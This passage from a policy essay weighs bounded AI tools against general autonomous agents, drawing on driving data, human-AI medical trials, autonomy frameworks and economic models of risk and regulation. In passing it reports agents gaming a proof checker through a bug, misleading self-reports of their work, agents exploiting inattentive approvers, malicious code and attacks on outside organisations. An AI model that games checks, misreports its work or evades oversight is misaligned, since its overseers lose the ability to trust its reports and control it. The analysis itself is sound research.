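Waymo's rates are higher for both groups partly because it counts more minor injuries and raises the human figure to account for unreported crashes. The two methods give almost the same difference, which is reassuring, though both depend on Waymo's own mileage and crash reports.

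Waymo's advantage varies by city. In the IIHS study, its overall crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. It was 3 percent higher in Austin, where Waymo had only two crashes. Almost half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

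Deaths are harder to assess. At the human rate, 50 million miles would produce about 1.1 fatal crashes. Waymo had none, but a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have about a one in three chance of also having none. Waymo's longer record is more informative. It implies about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance.

None of this shows that driverless cars in general are safe. Waymo's competitors do not publish comparable mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. Another company, Cruise, stopped driverless operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

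A driverless taxi is autonomous but narrow. It chooses its own lane and speed but can't decide to rent a server or hire another agent, so it belongs with the bounded tools in the AI barbell. The most autonomous cars have the best record, at least when Waymo runs them, so driving supports the advice to avoid a supervised middle but doesn't support avoiding autonomy.

One likely reason is that a driverless car doesn't need a person to rescue it within seconds. States that allow cars without a licensed driver on board generally require them to be able to stop on the shoulder or reach some other low-risk condition. Waymo employs people who assist its cars remotely, but a stopped car can wait for their answer. Many general agents have no comparably safe way to stop. An agent that stops halfway through reorganising a company's accounts may leave them in a worse state than if it had finished.

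### Doctors who share cases with AI

Supervision can work poorly even when the supervisor is alert and has time to think. In 2023, Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz published an experiment in which professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without predictions from an AI system. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. Confident predictions improved the diagnoses, but uncertain ones made them worse.

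The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as if they were independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. The researchers calculated that giving a case to the doctor alone or the AI alone would usually be better than giving it to a doctor assisted by AI.

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found a similar pattern across 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were mainly in tasks that required a decision, while tasks that involved creating something tended to show gains. Combining the two tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better.

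The experiments in both papers used systems that are now old. Better AI could make the problem worse, since people would outperform it at fewer tasks.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) ran a fact-checking experiment and found that people made less effort when they saw a confident prediction from the AI. The best policy let the AI decide the cases in which it was confident and left the rest to people, who could still see its prediction. Most of the benefit came from the cases the AI decided alone, and showing people its predictions added almost nothing.

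The Swedish MASAI trial is more encouraging for supervision. It compared two ways of reading breast cancer scans from more than 100,000 women. In the standard method, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, software rated each scan's risk, and a second radiologist read only the highest-risk scans. Radiologists working with the software found 29 percent more cancers with 44 percent less reading. No group relied on the AI alone, so the trial doesn't show whether the radiologists improved on the software. But it does show that people and AI can work well together when the software directs human attention to the cases that most need it.

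### What users of coding agents approve

Coding agents usually ask permission before they run a command or change a file, unless the user turns this off. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users of its agent Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. In a later post, the company said that users accept 93 percent of the requests they see.

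Most requests are probably harmless, so an acceptance rate of 93 percent doesn't prove that people are careless. But it does create the conditions Bainbridge described, in which a person looks for rare problems in a stream of routine events. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to stop approving every step and watch for signs of trouble instead.

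That may be a sensible use of their time when they are working on a copy of the code and can undo any change. It is less sensible if they rely on the agent's own account of its work, since Zhang found such accounts are sometimes seriously misleading. Anthropic's figures cover only its own product and don't show how many accepted requests a careful reviewer would have refused.

### The case for keeping a person in charge

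Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, defend the middle that a barbell would leave empty. They argue that the risks to people grow with each bit of control that users hand over, and that semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of risk and benefit than fully autonomous ones. They distinguish five levels:

1. The model produces text that has no effect on what the program does next.
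2. The model chooses between paths that a programmer has written.
3. The model chooses which function to run and with what inputs.
4. The model decides which steps to take, in what order and when to stop.
5. The model writes new code and runs it.

Only the last of the five levels counts as full autonomy. At the first four, developers control what code the agent can run, so they can, for example, prevent it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may get around such a barrier in a way nobody foresaw.

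Mitchell and colleagues examined how autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. Some benefits grow with autonomy, since a more autonomous agent can do more of a user's work. But errors can compound over many steps, and a person has fewer chances to stop them. The researchers found many foreseeable harms from giving up human control completely and no clear benefit.

Their historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, but people compared the reports with other warning systems and realised there was no attack. A system that responded automatically could have started a nuclear war. The people in this case could check the computer against an independent source of information, which many supervisors lack.

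In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a different definition. On their scale, a first-level system pursues objectives that people set, a second-level system adapts to changes in its surroundings, and a third-level system develops its own objectives. They accept autonomous AI as long as responsible people oversee it, and they think this requirement should never expire.

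There is also a practical argument for supervised autonomy. If regulators discouraged supervised agents, companies might dismiss the supervisors and keep the agents. Even a distracted supervisor catches some errors, and a careful supervisor can catch serious ones. In the AISI exercise, a human maintainer refused to accept an agent's malicious code.

Mitchell and colleagues argue more convincingly against the fifth level than for the other four. They base their argument on research literature and product descriptions, which don't show how often supervisors catch mistakes. Their semi-autonomous category is also very broad, including both a program that sorts customer messages and an agent that works through hundreds of steps while its user is away.

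Under their definition of full autonomy, a driverless taxi would fall below the top level even though nobody is driving, because it doesn't write itself new programs. A coding agent would reach the top level even if a programmer approved each command. They mainly object to a system with no fixed limit on what it can do, and a supporter of the AI barbell would share that objection.

### Levels based on what the person does

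*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) instead classifies agents by the user's role. It treats autonomy as a choice developers make, separate from how capable the agent is, so even a very capable agent can ask for approval before every action.

| User's role | What the user does | Where it is most suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans the work and asks the agent for help | High-stakes work that needs expertise |
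| Collaborator | Shares the planning and tasks, and can take over at any time | Work the agent can't fully do, or that the user wants to learn |
| Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads | Work that depends on what the user knows or prefers |
| Approver | Responds when the agent is stuck or wants to take an important action | Large numbers of low-stakes decisions |
| Observer | Watches, and can only switch the agent off | Closed environments, or tasks in which human involvement makes the result worse |

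Bainbridge's problems are mild at the top of the table, because an operator or collaborator does part of the work and so stays in practice. They become serious for approvers and observers. Feng and colleagues warn that bored approvers may agree to requests without thinking, and that an agent with its own goals could exploit this to gain more freedom. They also doubt that agents can reliably recognise which actions are important enough to need approval.

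### Which kinds of supervision are fragile

Bainbridge thought that supervision could sometimes work. She recommended shutting a process down automatically if doing so is simple and cheap. If the process can safely wait several minutes, a person has time to work out what is happening. Operators can keep their skills by running the process by hand for part of each shift or practising on a simulator, though nobody can simulate a fault they haven't imagined.

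Her advice suggests that a person can supervise an AI agent well when its actions are reversible, it works slowly enough for the person to respond, and its output is easier to check than to produce.

A programmer who reviews an agent's finished changes before adding them to a product can meet all three conditions. The changes are in a separate copy and can wait until tomorrow, and automated tests will find many mistakes. If the same agent can alter a live customer database, the programmer may have only seconds to notice a destructive command. Restoring the data may be impossible, and a message sent to 50,000 customers can't be recalled.

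Requiring approval only for actions like these helps, because a person who receives five serious requests a day will probably read them more carefully than one who receives 500 trivial ones. Ordinary code, like the guardrails Hong and colleagues tested, can flag the actions that need approval, so the agent doesn't have to make that judgement. This works only when somebody can list the dangerous actions in advance, so it suits agents with a narrow range of tasks.

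Supervision can fail one of the three conditions without being fragile. Radiologists may use AI predictions badly, but hospitals can measure how badly by comparing their diagnoses with later results. Partial automation in cars seems to add little safety, but each crash harms a limited number of people and researchers can count the crashes. These middle options are disappointing, but people can estimate their risks fairly well, and the ordinary remedy is to improve them or stop paying for them.

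Supervised autonomy is fragile in Taleb's sense when a person is the main safeguard against a rare and irreversible harm, and nobody knows how often that person would prevent it. A general agent with broad permissions can easily create this situation, especially if its supervisor sees only the agent's own summary. Months without an incident would be little evidence of the supervisor's reliability, because the supervisor may never have faced a real test. For processes that can fail within seconds, Bainbridge called for a reliable automatic response. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process.

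## What would be given up without general agents?

Restraint on general agents would mean giving up little if bounded tools could provide most of the same benefits. In *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre argues that tools can yield "(almost) everything humanity wants" and that people who gave up AGI might lose "surprisingly little". Society has barely begun to use the AI it already has, and some of the most capable systems, such as those that recognise speech or make scientific predictions, are narrow. The world already has nuclear physicists and medical researchers, so he would give them better tools instead of building machines to replace them. He concedes that cures for diseases would take longer, which he calls "a real cost".

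In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect the most impactful systems to be "fully autonomous agents". They accept that a system could in theory be superhumanly intelligent without pursuing goals, like an oracle that only answers questions. But like Gwern, they expect strong pressure to remove human oversight because it is slow and expensive. Their forecast is about impact, which isn't the same as benefit, and they don't estimate what people would lose by keeping human oversight.

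### Measured gains from narrow tools

Breast cancer screening provides some of the best evidence for Aguirre's argument. The software in the Swedish MASAI trial helped radiologists find more cancers with fewer scan readings, but some of those cancers might have been harmless growths that would never have caused symptoms. A better test of the software is whether fewer women are diagnosed with breast cancer in the two years or so after a clear scan.

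*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the rate of interval cancers among 105,915 women randomly assigned to breast cancer screening with or without AI. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so AI may not have reduced these cancers. But the researchers had decided in advance to accept screening with AI if it was no more than 20 percent worse, and it met that standard. Screening caught 80.5 percent of cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without it, and false alarms were equally rare. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

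Protein structure is a second field with large gains. In a blind test in 2020, research teams predicted protein shapes that laboratories had worked out but not yet published. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 typically placed the protein's backbone within about 1 ångström of its true position, less than the width of an atom. The next best method was off by about 2.8 ångströms.

Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2023 that their GraphCast model beat the leading conventional ten-day weather forecast on 90 percent of 1,380 measures. GraphCast produced each forecast in under a minute on a single chip.

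Narrow tools can also work without a specialist. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial in which software alone checked 900 people with diabetes for eye damage. It detected 87.2 percent of cases and cleared 90.7 percent of those without it.

### General models have caught up

All these tasks have a right answer that somebody can eventually check, and developers had plenty of past examples to train on. For years, narrow tools were the best AI for these tasks, but general-purpose models have recently overtaken them in some fields.

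In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems built for mathematics, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language. A year later, general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of six in ordinary language.

By the autumn of 2026, AI was solving problems that had defeated professional mathematicians. Genewein and colleagues list a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid, hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from OpenAI, and a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much faster quantum computers can be on certain problems. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November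 2026), a start-up's research system proved the conjecture on the third day of a run, using an unreleased Anthropic model.

In protein design, general models have only partly caught up with specialised ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reports that general-purpose models designed proteins by reasoning and writing code. According to *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), on the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five targets, and 35 of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory (10.9 percent) did. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported 19 percent, though in a separate experiment. Specialised models also supplied the amino-acid sequences for the GPT-6.2 designs and chose which ones to test.

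The general models did better on some other tasks. On a computer benchmark for building a protein around a required fragment, OpenAI's best internal model succeeded 43.7 percent of the time, compared with 27.8 percent for RFdiffusion, but GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. Oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that the general models are weak at predicting a whole structure from its sequence, the task AlphaFold was built for, and that they may have memorised some of the benchmark answers.

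Some specialised tools now start out as general models. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes GPT-4b micro, a small language model the company adapted for proteins. According to oskarpearson's summary, *OpenAI and Retro Biosciences Develop AI Model That Achieves 50x Improvement*, proteins the model redesigned led in laboratory tests to more than 50 times the usual expression of markers that show cells turning back into stem cells. A society that stopped developing general-purpose models would therefore also lose some future narrow tools.

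### Which gains needed an agent?

A general-purpose model can work with very few permissions, as the airline assistant described earlier does, so the table lists how general each model is separately from how much freedom it needed. The last column is a judgement about how much freedom each task requires, and developers may have allowed more.

| Gain | General-purpose model? | Long work without direction? | Need to act on the outside world? |
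|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening and weather forecasts | No | No | No |
| GPT-6 protein designs | Yes | Some, while writing and running code | No, because a laboratory made and tested the proteins |
| Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | Yes | Yes, into a third day | No |
| Translating 500,000 lines of software into another programming language | Yes | Yes, for up to two weeks | No, because a copy of the code is enough |

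The last example also comes from Genewein and colleagues. Like the proof, it required a system that could plan and correct its own work for days, so a rule against all autonomy would have prevented both. But neither task requires a system to send messages, spend money or choose a new goal. Both could be done on an isolated computer, with ordinary software checking the result.

How much would be given up therefore depends heavily on what governments restrict. MIRI's draft treaty limits training, so it would probably rule out new models that could deliver any of the last three gains, unless its technical body granted an exemption. Limiting agents' permissions instead could preserve nearly all of those gains.

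Isolation alone doesn't make the results trustworthy. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which a group of agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent discovered a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers, but had no power to stop the cheating. But false proofs are a nuisance rather than a catastrophe, and people can fix the checker.

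Keeping a person in charge can also lead to worse decisions. Sánchez reports a trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. They scored 76 percent with it and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. This is only one trial, with written cases instead of patients, and GPT-4 did not have to act on its own. But Aguirre wants people to keep making the important decisions, and in this trial, leaving the final diagnosis to doctors would have meant more errors than using GPT-4 alone.

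Agents that act freely in the world could also run laboratories, order materials or manage businesses. Abstention would certainly give up these gains, but there is much less evidence about their size. In medicine they may be smaller than the results in mathematics suggest. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) notes that AI has advanced more slowly in biology than in mathematics because biology depends on real experiments. An agent could shorten the time between experiments, but it can't make cells grow faster or reveal a drug's ten-year effects in one year.

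### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Even if general agents would bring large gains, people still have to decide how much risk of ruin those gains are worth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Stanford growth economist Charles Jones offers a simple way to think about this tradeoff. In his first model, society chooses to run a powerful AI for T years. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), but each year carries a risk δ of human extinction, so the total risk rises with T.

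Another year of AI adds g to consumption but puts everyone's life at risk. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Running the AI for longer is worthwhile as long as

δ × v < g.

In the United States, people value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so v, the ratio of the two, is about 6. This ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. Society should therefore stop when v reaches g/δ.

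Suppose the AI brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent risk of extinction each year. Jones admits that he made up the risk. Society should then stop when v reaches 10, and the time this takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones compares several possibilities, including these two, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's:

- With u = 6 + ln c, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. The value of a year of life reaches 10 only when people are 55 times richer, after 40 years. By then, the chance of extinction is 33 percent.
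- With u = 7 − 1/c, wellbeing is 6 today and can never exceed 7. The first doubling adds 0.5, the second adds 0.25, and all later growth together adds only another 0.25. In this case v = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is about 1.57. That takes four and a half years and carries a 4 percent chance of extinction.

If the annual risk is 2 percent instead of 1, g/δ is only 5. The value of a year of life already exceeds 5, so society shouldn't run the AI at all under either assumption.

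The second assumption seems more plausible. Under the first, a large enough fortune would justify almost any chance of killing everyone, an implication Jones himself finds unappealing. But his model includes only consumption, and the benefit that Aguirre admits would be delayed is better health.

### How much could tools change the answer?

Jones's second model includes health. Society either adopts the AI permanently, with a single risk of extinction at the start, or never adopts it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. If AI raises growth to 10 percent, and extra consumption loses value as in the second case above, society should accept an extinction risk of up to 4.9 percent. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 29 percent, because longer lives don't lose value the way extra consumption does.

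Under an AI barbell strategy, the alternative to general agents is a world with good tools. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, makes a related change to Jones's first model by letting the economy grow at 2 percent a year when the risky AI is off. This shortens the best length of time to run the AI from 37 years to 15 in one case, and makes running it at all a mistake in another.

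The same reasoning applies to the second model. The first row below contains Jones's results, and the other two apply his formula to a world in which tools provide some of the benefits.

| World with tools but no general agents | Acceptable risk if agents raise growth to 10% | Acceptable risk if agents also cut the death rate to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% growth, 1% death rate | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| 4% growth, 1% death rate | 2.4% | 27.2% |
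| 4% growth, 0.75% death rate | 2.3% | 16.5% |

Tools that only make people richer hardly affect the case for agents that would greatly extend life, but medical tools matter much more. If medical tools alone could achieve half of the reduction in deaths, the acceptable risk would fall from about 27 to 16.5 percent, which is still above the 10 percent chance of extinction that Scher and colleagues cite. If agents brought only wealth, a 10 percent risk would be far too high.

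Aguirre's concession about cures therefore weakens his case more than it seems to. That case is still strong if tools can provide most of the medical progress, or if agents wouldn't extend life much. Otherwise, Jones's model can favour accepting a frightening level of risk.

The model has a serious limitation, which Jones acknowledges. It treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people think extinction is much worse because nobody would be left to rebuild or have children. They would accept less risk than the table suggests.

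Giving more weight to future generations can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on how AI affects death rates. In a version of the model where AI brings unlimited wealth, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI has no effect on death rates, but rises from about 30 to 91 percent if AI halves them, since future people would live longer too.

### The cost of waiting

Aguirre replies that nobody has to give up these benefits forever. People can wait to build AGI until they know how to do it safely, and "almost everyone" will still enjoy the rewards, but there is no second chance if they rush and fail. This is the most appealing argument for restraint because it doesn't require anyone to show that the risk is high.

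But waiting is not reversible for people who die in the meantime. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. Bostrom is a philosopher who helped make extinction from AI a serious subject, so his argument for moving fairly quickly surprised many readers. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have dangerous surgery, when refusing it is also dangerous.

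In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 years. Launching it with a probability x of killing everyone increases average life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent. When Bostrom allows for safety research that reduces the risk over time, the best delay is usually no more than a few years.

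Bostrom makes clear that these results concern only people who are already alive. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that this leaves out future generations, whom many living people care about. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1 percent chance of everyone dying in exchange for living to 1,000. He thinks that, at the very least, a solid majority of the world's population should consent first. That seems right, since nobody could opt out of this gamble the way a patient can refuse surgery.

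Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) gives a rule that helps explain why the two sides are so far apart. Waiting reduces the risk from AI but leaves people exposed to other dangers. The best time to launch AGI is when another year of safety research would raise the chance of success by the same proportion as another year of those other dangers would lower the chance of surviving until launch.

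Suppose a launch today would have a 20 percent chance of causing extinction, and research cuts that risk by a tenth each year. If the aim is for humanity to survive, and other dangers carry a 0.1 percent chance of extinction a year, the best delay is about 29 years. If the aim is for a typical living person to survive, the other dangers include ordinary death, which has a chance of about 2.5 percent a year, and the best delay is about five months. Both calculations assume the same risk from AI, so disagreement about how long to wait is mainly about whose survival matters.

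The 170,000 deaths a day also overstate the harm of abstention, because tools may prevent some of them and superintelligence might not prevent the rest. But abstention may be harder to reverse than Aguirre suggests. Winter and Bullock (2026) observe in *Radical Optionality* that regulations tend to last longer than people expect. They argue that excessive regulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution.

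Winter and Bullock also argue that powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so abstaining from it could also risk ruin. That is possible, but the argument supports general agents only where tools wouldn't be enough. Vaccine design seems well suited to tools. Defence against cyberattacks is a harder case, because attackers may use agents even if the law forbids it. Genewein and colleagues report that AI has autonomously found and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. An isolated agent could do that work on a copy of the code. But stopping an attack on a live network within minutes would require an agent with much broader permissions.

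## Is a hard limit better than rules that tighten by degrees?

A barbell law would leave most AI free and forbid the rest. Governments usually regulate dangerous products by degrees, adding tests, licences and inspections as the risk rises. Gradual rules treat similar systems similarly, whereas a hard limit may allow one system and ban another that hardly differs from it. Economists have compared the two approaches since the 1970s, and which one they favour depends on how steeply harm rises and who learns about it first.

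### Weitzman's rule

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman compared two ways to control a harmful activity. A regulator can tax each unit and let companies choose the quantity, or it can fix the quantity. Under a tax, companies do more of the activity when it is unusually valuable, which they may be the only ones to know. Fixing the quantity makes no use of that knowledge but keeps the harm predictable.

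Suppose the benefit of one more unit falls by b with each unit, while the harm from one more unit rises by d. The company knows its benefits, but the regulator's estimate of them is wrong by a random amount with variance σ². If the regulator sets each rule as well as it can, the tax beats the limit on average by

σ²(b − d) / 2b².

The limit therefore wins when d is larger than b, which means that harm steepens faster than benefits fade.

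For example, suppose b is 1 and the first unit is equally likely to be worth 120 or 80. If d is 3, the best limit is 25 units and the best tax is 75 per unit. Under the tax, the company produces either 45 or 5 units, and society's average net gain is 850, compared with 1,250 under the limit. If d is only ⅓, the best limit is 75 units and the best tax is 25 per unit. The average net gain is then slightly higher under the tax, at 3,883 compared with 3,750 under the limit.

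An AI catastrophe looks like the extreme case of steep harm, with little damage until a system can escape control and enormous damage after that. This favours a limit only if the regulator has some idea where the steep part begins. Suppose a disaster that does 10,000 units of harm is equally likely to occur at any point between 0 and 100 units of development. Each unit of development then adds 100 to the expected harm. Because that amount stays constant, d is zero and the formula favours a tax.

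The formula also assumes that the company's benefits are unrelated to the harm. Robert Stavins showed in 1996 that limits do better than taxes when benefits and harm tend to rise together. That seems likely for general agents, since the abilities that make them valuable also make them dangerous, so a tax would let companies go furthest with the systems that most need restraint.

### A developer who learns in private

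*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) studies a problem closer to AI, in which the developer learns about the harm before the regulator does.

In the model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and the developer and the regulator start with the same belief about the odds. The developer raises the level of development step by step and learns along the way. It can stop at any time but can't undo what it has built. At any given belief, the developer wants to go at least as far as the regulator does, for instance because outsiders would bear part of the harm.

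The regulator can tax or subsidise each level of development. It can't make the payment depend on whether the technology turns out to be harmful, because that may become clear too late. It also doesn't know what the developer will learn, if anything, or how quickly. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore consider every way the developer's learning could go and look for the rule whose worst result is best.

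The winning rule has three parts: a fixed fee for taking part, no further tax up to a limit, and a prohibition beyond it. The limit is the level l that maximises

U(μ₀, l) − U(μ₀, 0) + V(μ₀, l).

Here U and V are the expected payoffs of the developer and the regulator, and μ₀ is the initial probability that the technology is beneficial. The fee equals what the developer would expect to gain by going to the limit without learning anything. Extra information can only make the project more attractive to the developer, so the regulator can count on receiving the fee.

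Leaving out any further tax keeps the developer sensitive to bad news. The developer is always keener to continue than the regulator, so whenever the developer stops voluntarily, the regulator would want to stop too. Good news is harder to handle because the regulator can't tell whether a developer who wants to continue is so confident that the regulator would agree, or just confident enough to accept a risk that falls mostly on other people. The developer has every reason to claim the former. The limit applies in either case, so the regulator doesn't need to know which is true.

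### How weak optimism defeats other rules

Suppose the technology has a 10 percent chance of being harmful. If it is beneficial, the developer and society each gain l from developing it to level l. If it is harmful, the developer loses 0.1l² and society loses 0.9l². With no further information, the developer would go to level 45, while a regulator acting for society would stop at 5. Development can't go beyond level 100, and the example leaves out tax revenue because money would do little to make up for a catastrophe.

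| Rule | Society's average result if the developer learns nothing | Society's average result if the developer slowly grows more confident |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | −142 | −538 |
| Tax of 0.8 per level | 2.3 | −50 |
| Limit at level 5 | 2.3 | At least 2.3 |

The tax looks as good as the limit when the developer learns nothing, because the developer stops at 5 in both cases. In the last column, each step beyond that point could reveal that the technology is harmful. Each time it doesn't, the developer becomes just confident enough to pay the tax on the next step. By level 50 the developer is 98 percent sure the technology is beneficial, but a regulator with the same confidence would have stopped at 30. By level 100 the developer is 99 percent sure, and the regulator would have stopped at 58. In just under 1 percent of cases, the developer reaches level 100 with a harmful technology and society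 loses 9,000.

Koh and Sanguanmoo call this weak optimism. They prove that, for a wide class of rules, the worst stream of news follows this pattern and society's loss can grow without bound as the technology advances. The pattern is plausible for technologies whose harms are rare and extreme, because a long run without disaster makes people overconfident about going further.

Their result doesn't rule out every gradual rule, because the danger comes from those that tighten too slowly. A tax that rises steeply enough would also stop the developer at some point, and they describe the hard limit as the extreme case of such a tax.

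The limit should also change if the regulator learns more about the risk. In the example, if the regulator found that the chance of harm was 5 percent rather than 10, it could raise the limit from 5 to about 10.6. Evidence of a higher risk would lower the limit and might end the project early. But only the regulator's own evidence should change the limit, because the limit is there to guard against a developer's assurances.

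### How well the model fits AI

Developers do learn privately. In November 2026, the independent evaluator METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted some of the material. The assumption that nobody can undo development is also realistic, since researchers would still know how they built a model after their company deleted it.

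Some of the model's other assumptions fit AI badly. It assumes a single developer, but several AI companies are racing one another. It also assumes that the regulator can measure how far development has progressed. Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest measuring this by the computation used in training, but that measure becomes less reliable as training methods improve.

The most serious problem is that the regulator may start with the wrong odds of harm. The limit protects against surprises in what the developer learns, but not against this error. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a study of experts and forecasters in which the 25th and 75th percentile estimates of extreme risks from AI differed by a factor of about 100. In the example, reducing the initial chance of harm from 10 percent to 0.1 percent raises the best limit from 5 to 555, so a technology that can't pass level 100 would need no limit.

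The winning rule isn't quite a barbell either. It leaves development free up to the limit, where a barbell investor would expect hidden danger. It also bases the limit on how far a technology has advanced rather than on what kind of technology it is. To support the AI barbell, a government would have to apply such a limit to general agents and exempt bounded tools.

### Adopting a risky technology by sector

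In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman reach a conclusion more favorable to gradual rules. In their model, a new technology makes every sector more productive but may cause a disaster that damages the sectors using it, some of which may then be unable to switch back to the old technology. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is dangerous.

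A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this leads to gradual adoption. Suppose the technology has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous technology has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster each year. The risk of disaster this year is then 2 percent. A sector should adopt the technology once that yearly risk, multiplied by what the sector would lose in a disaster, is smaller than its yearly gain.

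| Sector | Loss in a disaster, in years of gains | When to adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 40 | Now |
| Medical diagnosis | 100 | After about 8 years without a disaster |
| Power grids | 1,000 | After about 31 years without a disaster |

Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption should start slowly and then accelerate. If the potential damage grows in proportion to the productivity gains, society should be slower to adopt a technology that improves faster. Companies that don't bear the full damage will adopt too early. A single rule for every sector, such as a uniform tax, helps but generally can't produce the best result, so there is a case for temporary limits in the sectors where the damage could be greatest.

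This model suits a tool for reading scans or setting prices, but it suits general agents less well. Its sector limits work because a disaster harms those who adopted the technology. General agents can also harm outsiders, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. If an agent in advertising could attack a power grid, keeping agents out of power companies would not protect the grid. And if the possible loss is human extinction, it is the same whichever sector adopts agents first.

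The model also assumes that society learns about the danger at the same rate whatever anyone does. Koh and Sanguanmoo point to a 2024 paper by Joshua Gans in which people learn about the danger only if they adopt the technology. If that is closer to the truth, a ban on general agents would stop much of the learning that could justify lifting it. Testing agents in isolation could provide some of that learning, but it can't show how they behave among millions of users.

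### Building the capacity to regulate first

Governments might prepare now to choose a limit later, a strategy Winter and Bullock call radical optionality. They want governments to build strong regulatory institutions with flexible legal powers and the information to act if a serious danger becomes clear. Until then, they want governments to avoid rules that noticeably slow innovation.

Their reasoning is that AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution within ten years, but nobody knows what it will be able to do or which rules will help. Governments have often guessed badly. In 1992, Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to regulate home taping, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost immediately. But governments can't wait for certainty, because recruiting experts and setting up secure testing take years.

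Winter and Bullock think the stakes are so high that they would devote almost any amount of money and political effort to a measure, even one with a 95 percent chance of achieving nothing. They add that a sweeping ban has no realistic chance of passing soon, so people who want one should support building capacity in the meantime.

A supporter of a hard limit could accept all of this spending and still object to the order of events, because a government can lift a limit later but can't recall knowledge of how to build a dangerous system. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may stop being enough once transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing. They published their essay in April 2026. By the end of November, agents had attacked several outside organisations and METR had reported faster progress at Anthropic, so a supporter of a limit could argue that we have already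 reached that point.

Winter and Bullock would answer that rules are harder to lift than this suggests. That is a fair objection to a permanent ban, but a weaker one to a limit with a fixed review date. Their programme would also make a limit work better, because a regulator that could test models itself could move the limit for good reasons. A regulator with no experts would have to keep the original limit. The dispute is therefore whether a provisional limit should apply during the years it takes to build that capacity.

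### Amodei's tests, waiting periods and thresholds

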